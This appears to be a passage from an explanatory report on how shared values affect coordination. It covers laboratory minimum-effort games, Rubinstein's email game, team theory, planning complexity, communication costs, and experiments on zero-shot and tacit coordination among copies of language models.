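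Pairs of students with the same payoffs did much better than larger groups. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. Fixed pairs may therefore have succeeded partly because students could influence their partner's later choices, as well as because fewer people were involved.

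Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of similar experiments. By the fifth round, the groups had reached the following levels:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
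| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The sharpest drop comes when the third person joins. Crawford explains the effect of size with a simpler game with two effort levels. High effort earns 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always earns 1. If people from a large population meet in random pairs, high effort is the better choice as long as more than half the population chooses it, so a few people choosing low effort do no lasting harm. But if the whole population plays together, one person choosing low effort means that everyone who chose high effort earns 0. Players who adjust to what they have just seen will then all switch to low effort.

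In a related experiment with groups of nine, the payoff depended on the group's median effort, which one person can do little to change. Those groups settled at or near their first-round median, whatever it was. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, caution against comparing the two experiments directly, because the penalties for mismatched effort also differed.

### Growing a group slowly

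Weber was puzzled that large firms coordinate so much better than these large groups. He suspected that starting small helps, because the founders can establish a habit of high effort and newcomers who know about it can expect it to continue.

To test this, he used almost the same game with groups of 12 students. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students played alone for several rounds before the others joined, nearly always one at a time. The newcomers had seen what the lowest effort was in every earlier round, and everyone knew this.

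The first time these nine groups played with all 12 members, their lowest efforts were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. In three more sessions, groups grew in the same way, but newcomers did not learn what had happened before they joined. The lowest effort in all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

Growth therefore worked only when newcomers knew the group's history, and even then it failed in a third of the groups before or as they reached full size. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Students within a session influence each other, so Weber also ran a cautious test that counted each session as one observation. In that test, the difference between the grown groups and the controls was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

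The groups also learned unintended lessons. In one session, the minimum happened to fall by 1 when someone joined. The members came to expect a drop with each new arrival and lowered their effort accordingly, which caused the drop they expected. In a separate experiment, Weber let four students act as managers and decide how fast to add people. All four went too fast and saw the minimum drop. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7.

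Other researchers have since produced large, efficient groups without a manager. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave and merge groups in a game where larger groups were more productive. Most communities ended up with large groups whose members put in high effort. Small founding groups set a norm of maximum effort and didn't overreact when effort dipped for a round, and players who had at first doubted the norm came to follow it.

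Devetag and Ortmann think that the early experiments gave too gloomy an impression. Their survey confirms that many researchers have reproduced the collapse, with groups as small as six, but it also describes experiments in which people coordinated better because the best outcome paid more, effort cost less or the game lasted longer. They conclude that settling on a poor equilibrium is probably the exception, inside and outside the laboratory. The laboratory game does combine several unfavourable conditions: the players are strangers, they cannot talk, and any one of them can ruin the result for everyone.

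### Would shared values have prevented the collapse?

The students in these experiments all faced the same payment rule, but each earned money individually. When one student chose 7 and another chose 1, the first got $0.10 and the second got $0.70, so this was not a common-interest game, in which all players get the same payoff. The experiments show that doubt about what others will do can keep a group from carrying out a plan that everyone prefers, but they don't show how a group with shared values would have done.

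*The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (Chen and Chen, 2011) comes closer to testing this. In its experiment, 216 people played a minimum-effort game in pairs for 50 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player chose an effort from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the pair's two efforts minus 0.75 times their own. When earlier players without a common identity faced the same deduction, they drifted towards the lowest effort.

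Some participants received only a red or green card that assigned them to a group. Others also spent ten minutes in an online chat with their group, trying to work out whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted two pictures. The cards alone had no significant effect. But people who chatted and then played only with their own group chose efforts about 24 units higher than people without groups. Effort moved towards the maximum in all three of these sessions. People who played only with members of the other group did no worse than those without groups.

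Chen and Chen explain the result by supposing that players put a weight α on the average payoff of the others and 1 − α on their own. In their model, when players learn from repeated play and make almost no random mistakes, they end up at high effort if the cost of effort, as a share of its benefit, is below

c* = 1 / [n(1 − α)]

Two selfish players (α = 0) choose low effort when its cost is 0.75, because that exceeds the threshold c* of 0.5. At the same cost, players choose high effort once α exceeds 1/3. This is less than the α of 1/2 at which they would value both players equally, so they can reach the better equilibrium without fully sharing values.

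The formula also qualifies the earlier calculation. If a member values everyone in a group of n equally, 1 − α is 1/n and c* is 1, regardless of group size (this substitution is this report's, not Chen and Chen's). Members should then eventually settle on high effort, as long as it is worth its cost. The earlier table gives the confidence members need for a single decision, whereas Chen and Chen's model concerns where they end up after learning. If the model is right, members with fully shared values would gradually gain the confidence they need, even in a large group.

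However, Chen and Chen tested it only with pairs. The chat may also have worked by making people more confident in their partners, rather than by making them care more about their partners' earnings. Having fewer possible partners may also have helped the people who met only their own group, as a referee of the study pointed out. They had five possible partners, while people without groups had eleven.

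Small groups also generally did better than large ones in an experiment where group members truly shared a goal. In *Adaptive group coordination*, each member of a group submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a randomly chosen target. Members cannot communicate, but they get feedback on the group's result and can try again.

A large group can overshoot when every member tries to correct the whole error. If the total is 12 too low and all five members add 12, the next total will be 48 too high. The groups improved with practice as members reacted less strongly to feedback. In large groups, members also took on different roles without being told to, and each behaved more consistently. They had to work out a division of labour themselves because their common goal did not provide one.

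### Messages that never create common knowledge

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that a few messages are sometimes not enough to get two people to act together.

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between A and B. They usually do best if both choose A, but occasionally conditions change and they do best if both choose B. Only Ann can observe the conditions. Each gets 1 if they both choose the right action and 0 if they both choose the wrong one. If they choose differently, whoever chose B loses 2 and the other gets 0.

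When conditions favour B, Ann's computer automatically sends Ben a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Ann and Ben each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

If Ben gets no message, most likely nothing has changed, so he chooses A. If Ann's computer sends one message and gets no confirmation, either her message was lost (probability 0.1) or Ben's confirmation was (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Ben heard nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. Even if Ben switches to B as soon as he hears from her, Ann expects 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58 from B and 0 from A. So she chooses A, although she knows B would be better for both of them.

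Similarly, if Ben receives one message and nothing more, his confirmation more likely than not got lost. He knows that Ann would then choose A, so he chooses A too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. As long as Ann chooses A under normal conditions, the only equilibrium is for both to always choose A. However many messages get through, one of the players can't be sure that the last one arrived, so the change in conditions never becomes common knowledge.

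Ann is cautious partly because she would bear the loss if she switched alone. The result changes if she and Ben each value their total payoff (again the author's calculation). Suppose Ann has had no confirmation and believes that Ben switches as soon as he gets a message. Choosing B gives an expected total of 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.11. Choosing A gives 0.47 × (−2) = −0.95, because Ben would be alone if he had already switched. Ann should therefore choose B. The rule "switch at the first message" is now an equilibrium, and it fails only when the first message gets lost.

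But always choosing A is also an equilibrium. If Ann expects Ben to ignore her messages, switching alone would lower their payoff by 2. Shared values make a good rule possible here, but Ann and Ben still need to know they are both following it.

### Sharing values without knowing it

Ann's calculation also assumes that she knows Ben's values. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in an online discussion about groups of autonomous agents. When Dai repeated his view that shared values make coordination much easier, Ngo replied that sharing values is different from trusting each other. His example was a dictatorship whose citizens all hate the dictator but can't act together to remove him.

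Dai objected that such citizens do not have the same values in his sense, because they are mostly selfish and each would prefer others to take the risk of rebelling. He was referring to two AIs with the same utility function over states or histories of the world and the same prior (the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence).

Ngo argued that a dictatorship could survive for a while even if every citizen were selfless, while accepting that the example was imperfect. The minimum-effort game shows how. If a rebellion needs a thousand people and everybody expects the others to stay at home, a selfless citizen who rebels alone will die without freeing anyone.

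He also argued that agents with the same values might not be certain that they share them, and would then prefer to keep resources rather than hand them over. In his view, this recreates standard problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

A numerical example, which is the author's and not Ngo's, shows that this can happen. Two AIs each hold a resource that the other could use better. By the lights of the values they in fact share, a resource is worth 2 if its owner keeps it and 3 if the owner gives it to the other. But each AI thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other shares its values, and it counts a resource in the hands of an AI with different values as worthless. Giving its own resource away is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to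 it, compared with 2 for keeping it. The other AI's resource is worth 3 to it if the other hands it over and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if not. Each AI's expected totals are:

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **This one gives** | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| **This one keeps** | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Each AI expects to do better by keeping, whatever the other does, so both keep, although each expects more from mutual giving (4.8) than from mutual keeping (3.2). This is a prisoner's dilemma between two AIs with identical values. They get 4 when they could have had 6. The dilemma disappears once each is more than two-thirds sure that the other shares its values, because giving is then worth more than the 2 it would get by keeping.

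Dai's definition allows for this case, because two AIs can start with the same prior and still be unsure about each other's utility functions if the prior allows for several kinds of AI. What follows depends on how well they can check each other's values. Being able to verify a new mind while building it, as Dai suggested AIs could when he wrote about merging, would favour his view, while having to judge each other from behaviour alone would favour Ngo's.

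Ngo and Dai also disagreed about a remedy. Ngo suggested that agents who want different things can still cooperate through "procedural values" such as honesty. In small towns, for example, people leave goods beside an honesty box and trust strangers to pay. Honest citizens could likewise make it common knowledge that they all hate the dictator. Dai thought that ordinary game theory explains the honesty box, since a thief risks ruining their reputation for a trivial gain. He accepted that people may follow such values as shortcuts when they can't work out the best strategy, but doubted that this would matter much when the stakes are large. Ngo thought it would, because in practice groups instil habits and ethics in their members rather than leaving each one to work out a strategy from its final goals.

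### When announcing a plan is enough

Many of these problems can be solved if someone announces a plan. The lost couple need only one phone call. Shared values make an announcement more useful, because listeners who know the speaker shares their values have no reason to suspect a trick. Once everyone expects the others to follow the best plan, nobody can improve the result by doing something else.

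Announcements help even self-interested people coordinate. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross in which two players each chose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always paid 800. The risky action paid 1,000 if both chose it and 0 otherwise, so a self-interested player needed to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other would choose it too. Without communication, pairs often failed to reach the better outcome. Many still failed when only one player could send a message, but the problem disappeared when both could. By this report's calculation, a player who valued the pair's total would need to be only 40 per cent sure, so a single announcement might well be enough for members with shared values.

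Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate efficiently even when their members can communicate. One reason is that an announcement has to reach and convince everyone. Suppose each member independently has a 99 per cent chance of hearing a plan and following it. In the game with a cost of 1/2, that is enough to persuade a member of a group of 100 who values the group's total, since she needs to be only 94.8 per cent confident in each of the others. But the chance that all 100 follow the plan is only 37 per cent. In a group of 1,000 she needs to be 99.24 per cent confident in each of the others, so 99 per cent is not enough and she should hold back. A public meeting avoids much of this difficulty, because the members can see that the others have heard.

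Announcing a plan can also fail if two members announce different plans at once, or if events move too fast for anyone to speak. The group can avoid these failures by choosing a leader in advance. But as Ngo pointed out, a group that relies on a leader becomes vulnerable to anyone who can impersonate or corrupt that leader, and members who reliably follow instructions will then follow the wrong ones. Even an honest leader can announce a bad plan if the facts that would reveal a better one are scattered among the members.

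## What is lost when members with one goal know different things?

The economist Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed starting the scientific study of organisations with an especially simple kind, which he called a team. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different actions and may have different information. Holmstrom's self-interested workers would not be a team, because each wanted more pay for less effort.

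In team theory, members have no conflicting interests and agree in advance on a rule for each to follow, which removes most of the problems described so far. If a team still does worse than one person who knew everything its members know, it is because the information is dispersed among them.

### Two workshops and one unknown number

Suppose one workshop makes left shoes and another makes right shoes, and each has to choose its output before it knows the demand. Let t be the amount by which demand will differ from its usual level, and let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which the workshops change their usual output. Both want output to match demand and left shoes to match right shoes, so they share the loss

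(a₁ − t)² + (a₂ − t)² + (a₁ − a₂)²

Suppose t follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each workshop gets its own estimate, s₁ or s₂, which equals t plus an independent error with the same distribution as t.

If the workshops can't communicate and each multiplies its estimate by some number c, the expected loss is

2(1 − c)² + 2c² + 2c²

The 2(1 − c)² term is the loss from responding too little to real changes in demand. One 2c² term is the loss from responding to errors, and the other is the loss from mismatched shoes, which occurs because the two workshops make different errors. The total loss is smallest at c = 1/3, where it is 4/3.

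A workshop that only wanted to predict demand would use c = 1/2, because half the variation in its estimate is error. If both did that, the loss would be 3/2. They do better by responding less than their own evidence justifies, because errors in their estimates also make their choices differ.

If they pool their estimates, both choose (s₁ + s₂)/3. The shoes always match, and the loss falls from 4/3 to 2/3. Half of the original loss therefore arose because each member knew only one estimate. The rest remains because even two estimates don't reveal t exactly.

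| What the workshops know | Best choices | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both 0 | 2 |
| Each knows its own estimate | s₁/3 and s₂/3 | 4/3 |
| The second also knows the first's estimate | s₁/2 and (5s₁ + 2s₂)/12 | 11/12 |
| Both know both estimates | Both (s₁ + s₂)/3 | 2/3 |
| Both know t | Both t | 0 |

A message in one direction removes five-eighths of the loss from dispersal. That loss grows as matching matters more. If the mismatch term counts w times as much, the best c is 1/(2 + w) and the total loss is 2(1 + w)/(2 + w), while the loss with pooled estimates stays at 2/3. With w = 8, each workshop uses only a tenth of its estimate and the total loss is 1.8, little better than if they knew nothing.

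These calculations used only rules that multiply an estimate by a fixed number, but more complicated rules would not help here. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's result that such linear rules are optimal when the uncertain quantities are normal and the loss is quadratic (a sum of squares and products, as it is here). Radner also proved that in smooth, bowl-shaped problems like this one, a set of rules that no single member can improve alone is the best set for the team. So the workshops can't get stuck with a worse plan, the way the two drivers could on the less comfortable side of the road.

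### When an action is also a message

The workshops' choices didn't affect what either of them saw. After Radner's work, control engineers widely believed that linear rules would also be best when one member's action affected what another saw, as long as the uncertainty was normally distributed and the loss quadratic. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen refuted this with a two-member counterexample.

The first member sees exactly where an object lies on a line and can move it, but the team incurs a large penalty for the movement. The second member then sees the object's new position through random noise and has to guess where it is. Guessing carries no penalty in itself, but the team is also penalized for the squared error of the guess.

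Suppose the object's starting position has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the noise has standard deviation 1, and moving the object a distance d incurs a penalty of 0.04d². The best pair of linear rules has an average total penalty of 0.96. If the first member instead moves the object to +5 whenever it starts on the positive side and to −5 whenever it starts on the negative side, the average penalty for movement is 0.40. The second member can then almost always tell which of the two positions the object is in, so its guesses add almost no penalty, and the total is less than half that of the linear rules.

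The movement is a message as well as an action, and it improves the result only if the second member knows the code. If the second member doesn't know the code and interprets its reading as if nobody had moved the object, the total is about 1.37, which is worse than if the first member had done nothing. Sharing a goal gives both members a reason to use the code, but the second member still has to learn what the code is.

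Engineers had also hoped to solve such problems in two steps, first estimating the facts and then acting as if the estimates were true. Witsenhausen's example showed that this can fail in a team, because the best action depends partly on what it will reveal to someone else. Ho and Chu showed in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* that linear rules are optimal again if later members know everything that the earlier members who affect them knew, since nobody then needs to signal.

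More generally, Yüksel and Saldi (2016) found that many convenient mathematical properties of problems with one fully informed decision-maker do not extend to a large class of team problems. One of these is convexity, which here means roughly that any random mixture of the results of two possible strategies can also be produced by a single strategy. One person can do this by tossing a coin to choose between the two strategies, but a team may not have a coin toss that all its members can see.

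### The difficulty of finding the best plan

Even when a team could do well, somebody has to work out its rules. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem of finding a team's best rules is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the shortest route through many cities.

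Planning over many steps is even harder. Computer scientists model it as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every member sees part of the situation and chooses an action. The actions and chance then determine the next situation and a reward that all members share. A plan specifies what each member should do after every sequence of observations that member might make.

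Suppose two members each have two possible actions and make one of two possible observations after each step. A three-step plan must specify an action at the start, after each of the two possible first observations, and after each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes seven decisions, so each member has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans and the pair has 16,384. For h steps, each member has 2^(2^h − 1) possible plans. With five steps, each member has about 2 billion and the pair has about 5 × 10¹⁸.

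In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and co-authors published a proof that finding the best plan is *NEXP-complete* even with only two members, when the number of steps is limited to the number of possible situations. This makes it one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve every case of an NEXP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, which they only suspect for NP-hard problems.

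As far as anyone knows, a single decision-maker with a partial view has an easier task than a team does, because it can condense its whole history into a set of probabilities for the current situation. A team member also has to consider what the others may have seen and how they would have reacted to it.

The theorem concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Many practical problems have features that make planning easier, such as tasks that barely affect each other. If members can share every observation at every step with no penalty, the problem reduces to that of one decision-maker. A team may also accept a good plan instead of the best one, though the theorem doesn't imply that a good plan is easy to find. Still, the theorem applies to members with identical rewards, so matching values alone is not enough to make joint planning easy.

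### Letting small groups decide together

Members can discuss their actions in small groups, an arrangement between complete separation and complete central control. Suppose two nurses, Ann and Ben, serve four villages, and the team gains 1 for each village that at least one of them visits. Ann can visit either East alone or both West and North. Ben can visit either West alone or both East and South.

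If Ann visits East and Ben visits West, the team gains 2. If only Ann changes her route, she adds North but leaves East without a nurse, so the total is still 2. The same happens if only Ben changes his. Neither nurse can improve the result alone, but if both change, they reach all four villages and the team gains 4.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, study common-interest games in which any group of up to k members can decide together. In a *k-strong equilibrium*, no such group can raise the shared welfare by changing its own members' actions. The best possible outcome is always a k-strong equilibrium, so at least one exists. The *k-strong price of anarchy* is the shared welfare in the worst k-strong equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. For the nurses, this ratio is 1/2 when k is 1 and 1 when k is 2.

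Ferguson and colleagues give a method for calculating the exact guarantee in problems where members choose among resources or tasks. In covering problems like the nurses', where a second visit adds nothing, their method gives the following guarantee for n members:

(n − 1) / (2n − k − 1)

| Largest group that decides together, out of 20 members | Guaranteed share of the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
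| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 20 | 100% |

Letting small groups decide together therefore adds little to the guarantee, and even letting half the members do so guarantees only two-thirds of the best result. The guarantee for groups of ten also requires every possible group of ten to have looked for an improvement, and 20 people can form 184,756 such groups.

These percentages are for the least favourable problems. In a longer study, *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) simulated 25 agents choosing among 100 resources. Groups of one to five agents revised their choices in random order. Larger groups reached high welfare much more regularly, but each revision took more computing, since five agents with ten options each have 100,000 joint options to compare. Smaller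 groups reached moderate welfare with less computing.

The same study found that a team can often get a better guarantee if its members pursue something other than the team's true goal. For example, suppose a manager tells the nurses that a second visit to a village is worth 0.4, although it is really worth nothing. If Ann changes her route alone, the total by this slightly wrong measure rises from 2 to 2.4. Ben then gains by changing too, and they reach all four villages. Under the accurate objective, Ann would gain nothing by changing alone, so the nurses could stay stuck on their original routes.

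### Losing sight of one member

Members of Ferguson's groups can see what everyone else is doing. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) study what happens when one member can no longer see another's actions. That member has to judge its options by a substitute payoff, such as the highest, lowest or average payoff it might be getting.

Welfare is scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, and ε is the most that the hidden member can change the payoff by switching actions. If ε is small, one might expect the lost link to do little harm.

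When all members have identical payoffs, an optimistic stand-in gives some protection. If a member assumes that a member whose action it cannot see is doing whatever is best for both, the best outcome remains an equilibrium, though the group may not settle there. Brown and colleagues study members who take turns revising their actions, usually choosing the best one but occasionally making a mistake. With every link working, the group spends almost all its time at the best outcome as mistakes become rare. But they prove that for any ε above 0, there is an identical-payoff game in which losing one link makes the group settle on outcomes worth at most ε. No reasonable choice of stand-in prevents this.

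Hiding the same member from everybody else can be less harmful. If all the others use the optimistic stand-in, the group loses at most ε. In the example behind the bad result, a third member who can still see the hidden one helps drive the group to the poor outcome. Brown and colleagues suggest that deliberately cutting an unreliable member's links might sometimes be worthwhile, but they don't recommend it without more research.

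They also show that small games are safer. In a game with K combinations of actions, a group that uses the highest, lowest or average payoff as its stand-in keeps at least 1 − 8εK of the best welfare. If ε is 0.001, five members with two actions each (32 combinations) keep at least 74 per cent. With seven members (128 combinations), the formula guarantees nothing. These results, like the theorem about planning, show what can go wrong but not how often.

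### Does cheap communication remove the problem?

The workshops needed to exchange only two numbers to remove the loss from dispersal, and faster, easier communication is sometimes the answer. According to *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, the US Army and Marines held opposite sides of Grenada during the invasion of the 1980s but had incompatible radios. An army officer who needed to reach the marines had to walk to a pay phone and go through Fort Bragg, a base in the United States, which compatible radios would have made unnecessary.

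In one of the essay's less simple cases, when customers call a car dealership, the sales staff don't know which cars the marketing staff have advertised. The two groups could easily talk but don't often do so, and they would also have to put the information into a form the sales staff could use. The essay argues that putting the right two or three people in a room for a day would solve most coordination problems, but that the hard part is finding them. It also expects such problems to become more common as communication gets easier, because people deal with more others and have less time for each. A commenter objected that differing aims and lack of trust are nearly always involved as well, and may be why people don't share information.

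Sharing knowledge also gets harder as a group grows, even when everyone is willing to talk. Linking each of n members to every other takes n(n − 1)/2 links. A hierarchy needs far fewer. The table shows a hierarchy in which each manager receives reports from ten people, spends an hour on each report and passes a summary upwards.

| Members | Links between all pairs | Links in the hierarchy | Managers | Hours for reports to reach the top |
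|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 110 | 11 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,110 | 111 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 1,111,110 | 111,111 | 60 |

Computer networks make it easy to link members, since one message can go to everybody at once. But members still need time to read what they receive. If each of 1,000 people sends everyone an hourly report that takes a minute to read, each person gets almost 17 hours of reading every hour.

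But members may not need most of those reports. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) model n enterprises that share a scarce resource, such as a raw material. Each enterprise's manager knows its production conditions, a resource manager knows the total supply, and they all want to maximise the same index of total output. Groves and Radner compare arrangements ranging from no communication to everyone knowing everything.

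In one arrangement, the resource manager sends each enterprise a price, and each replies with the amount it would demand at that price. With 100 enterprises this takes 200 messages, whereas sending every enterprise's details to all the others would take 9,900. Yet the team does just as well as it would if the enterprises sent the manager full details of their production. The percentage of the benefit it loses compared with complete communication approaches zero as the number of enterprises grows, because local differences average out and each enterprise needs to know less about the others.

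This is good news for large groups with shared values, but the model assumes that output is a quadratic function of the decisions, that local conditions vary independently, and that the team knows the best rules for using the messages. Under these rules, enterprises don't simply maximise their own profits at a common price. Groves and Radner also ignored incentives, and suggested imagining the managers as computers that an engineer has programmed for the good of the whole system.

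A single exchange is also quick, whereas information that passes through many people arrives late. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, represents managers as information processors with limited capacity and judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. Dividing the work saves time, although each layer of managers adds delay. In the table's hierarchy, reports from 1,000 members reach the top in 30 hours, while one manager would need 1,000 hours to read them all.

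Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, weigh the advantages of size against delays in processing information. Larger organisations can spread risks and share information and costs, but the delays make them rely less on recent information.

How much this matters depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose demand has a correlation of 0.99 with its value an hour earlier. An exact report from 30 hours ago then accounts for 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent, of the variance in current demand, and one from 60 hours ago accounts for 30 per cent. If the hourly correlation is 0.95, the 30-hour-old report accounts for only 5 per cent.

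Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds that delay and administrative costs limit the size of a hierarchy, because the top office eventually costs more than its decisions are worth. A hierarchy can be larger if lower offices make some decisions, but the best size is smaller when conditions change faster. Faster processing helps only if conditions don't speed up to match. When much of what members track is one another's behaviour, and they have all become faster, a report can be as out of date after a second as it used to be after a day.

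## Do copies of one AI model coordinate with each other?

Two football teammates both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning goal. People rarely have exactly the same objective, as Hammond and colleagues point out, whereas a developer can easily give several AI agents the same one. (An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions.) Experiments with copies of one model can therefore test the effect of shared values more directly than experiments with students playing for their own money.

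Copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They may also have the same instructions, and a task may give them all the same payoff. But being identical does not by itself give copies shared values, as with the two robots at one charging point.

Hammond and colleagues ran a driving experiment with agents that had the same goal but different weights. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move to the left. A separate model described each road scene to both versions, and each chose an action for its own car. The two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

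Both versions had the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, but training them to do it in different ways was enough to make them fail most of the time. The experimenters created this mismatch on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often conventions clash in practice.

### Meeting a partner for the first time

Researchers call it *zero-shot coordination* when agents that learned separately have to work together the first time they meet, without discussing it beforehand. Two publications from 2020 shaped the field. In one, Nolan Bard and co-authors proposed the card game Hanabi as a challenge for AI. Its players win or lose together, and each can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited number of hints.

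Programs usually learned cooperative games through self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. This lets it develop a private code in which, for instance, a hint about red cards might mean "play your oldest card". A separately trained partner would not understand that hint. Hengyuan Hu and co-authors proposed *Other-Play*, a training rule that prevents a program from relying on arbitrary differences between equivalent options. If swapping red and blue changes nothing important in the game, the program won't learn a code that depends on which is which.

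Language models can play from a written description of the rules, without any practice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested them on nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one game, Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share one score, which rises by 10 if Bob is right and falls by 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light that Bob will see, but they have not agreed what it means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which takes 5 off the score and leaves the pair with a guaranteed 5. Either player can instead drop out for a reward of 1 or less.

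Suppose Bob interprets Alice's signal correctly with probability q. If he guesses, the average score from signalling is

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

which is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4. Without an agreed code q is 1/2, and signalling earns nothing on average. Alice should therefore remove the wall.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the light's natural meaning. Gemini used its code so consistently that it did well when paired with itself.

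The other models did not have this advantage. Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself, which should have helped if the model had a settled idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases before being told this, but in only about 5 per cent afterwards, when it otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time before being told, but only about half the time afterwards when the animal was a dog.

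Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on. One plausible explanation is that a copy that sees a cat thinks the light is a natural sign for a cat, while a copy that sees a dog thinks the same about a dog. Each is then too confident that its partner will agree. To use their similarity well, the copies would have to settle on a rule for both animals before considering which one was there.

Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast copies both had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, not just this one. Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that could play either role. The programs did well when one program played both roles, but much worse when paired with a program the same model had written separately. The models often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog", but disagreed about how to apply it. Some matched "cat" with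 "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so matched "cat" with "off". Even a consistent alphabetical rule might fail between languages, since the German for dog, *Hund*, comes before *Katze*, the word for cat.

The models did better when the descriptions suggested one obvious match. In a game where the natural pairing was A with 1 and C with 2, programs written by different models scored nearly perfectly. Older methods, which ignore the meaning of labels, would have earned a safer, smaller reward. In another game that depends on the meaning of hints, models that chose their actions one at a time did as well as people.

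A shared instruction also helped. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one, and any division of roles that could be reversed. Agents in Cat and Dog then consistently removed the wall. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. But the instruction sometimes made agents too cautious, so they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have developed a code by watching each other.

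### Do models notice the same things?

Copies might match more easily when they can choose something that stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

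In one version, a participant just picked an option. In another, two partners each scored points only if they chose the same option, so they had identical payoffs. The score below is the chance that two randomly chosen participants match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choices score about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5. The Llama and Qwen columns each combine the answers of two or three closely related models with similar but not identical weights.

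| Questions and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In most of these comparisons, the models matched at least as often as people did. But they matched nearly as often when they had no partner, whereas people matched much more often when they were trying to. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from giving similar answers anyway, and much less from working out what a partner would choose.

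This advantage shrinks when the models are less alike. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixture of families. People did clearly better than a pool of three families on the Nottingham questions. In one question, nearly all the people who had to match each other's answers chose to win money, while models most often chose chocolate. In another, which listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

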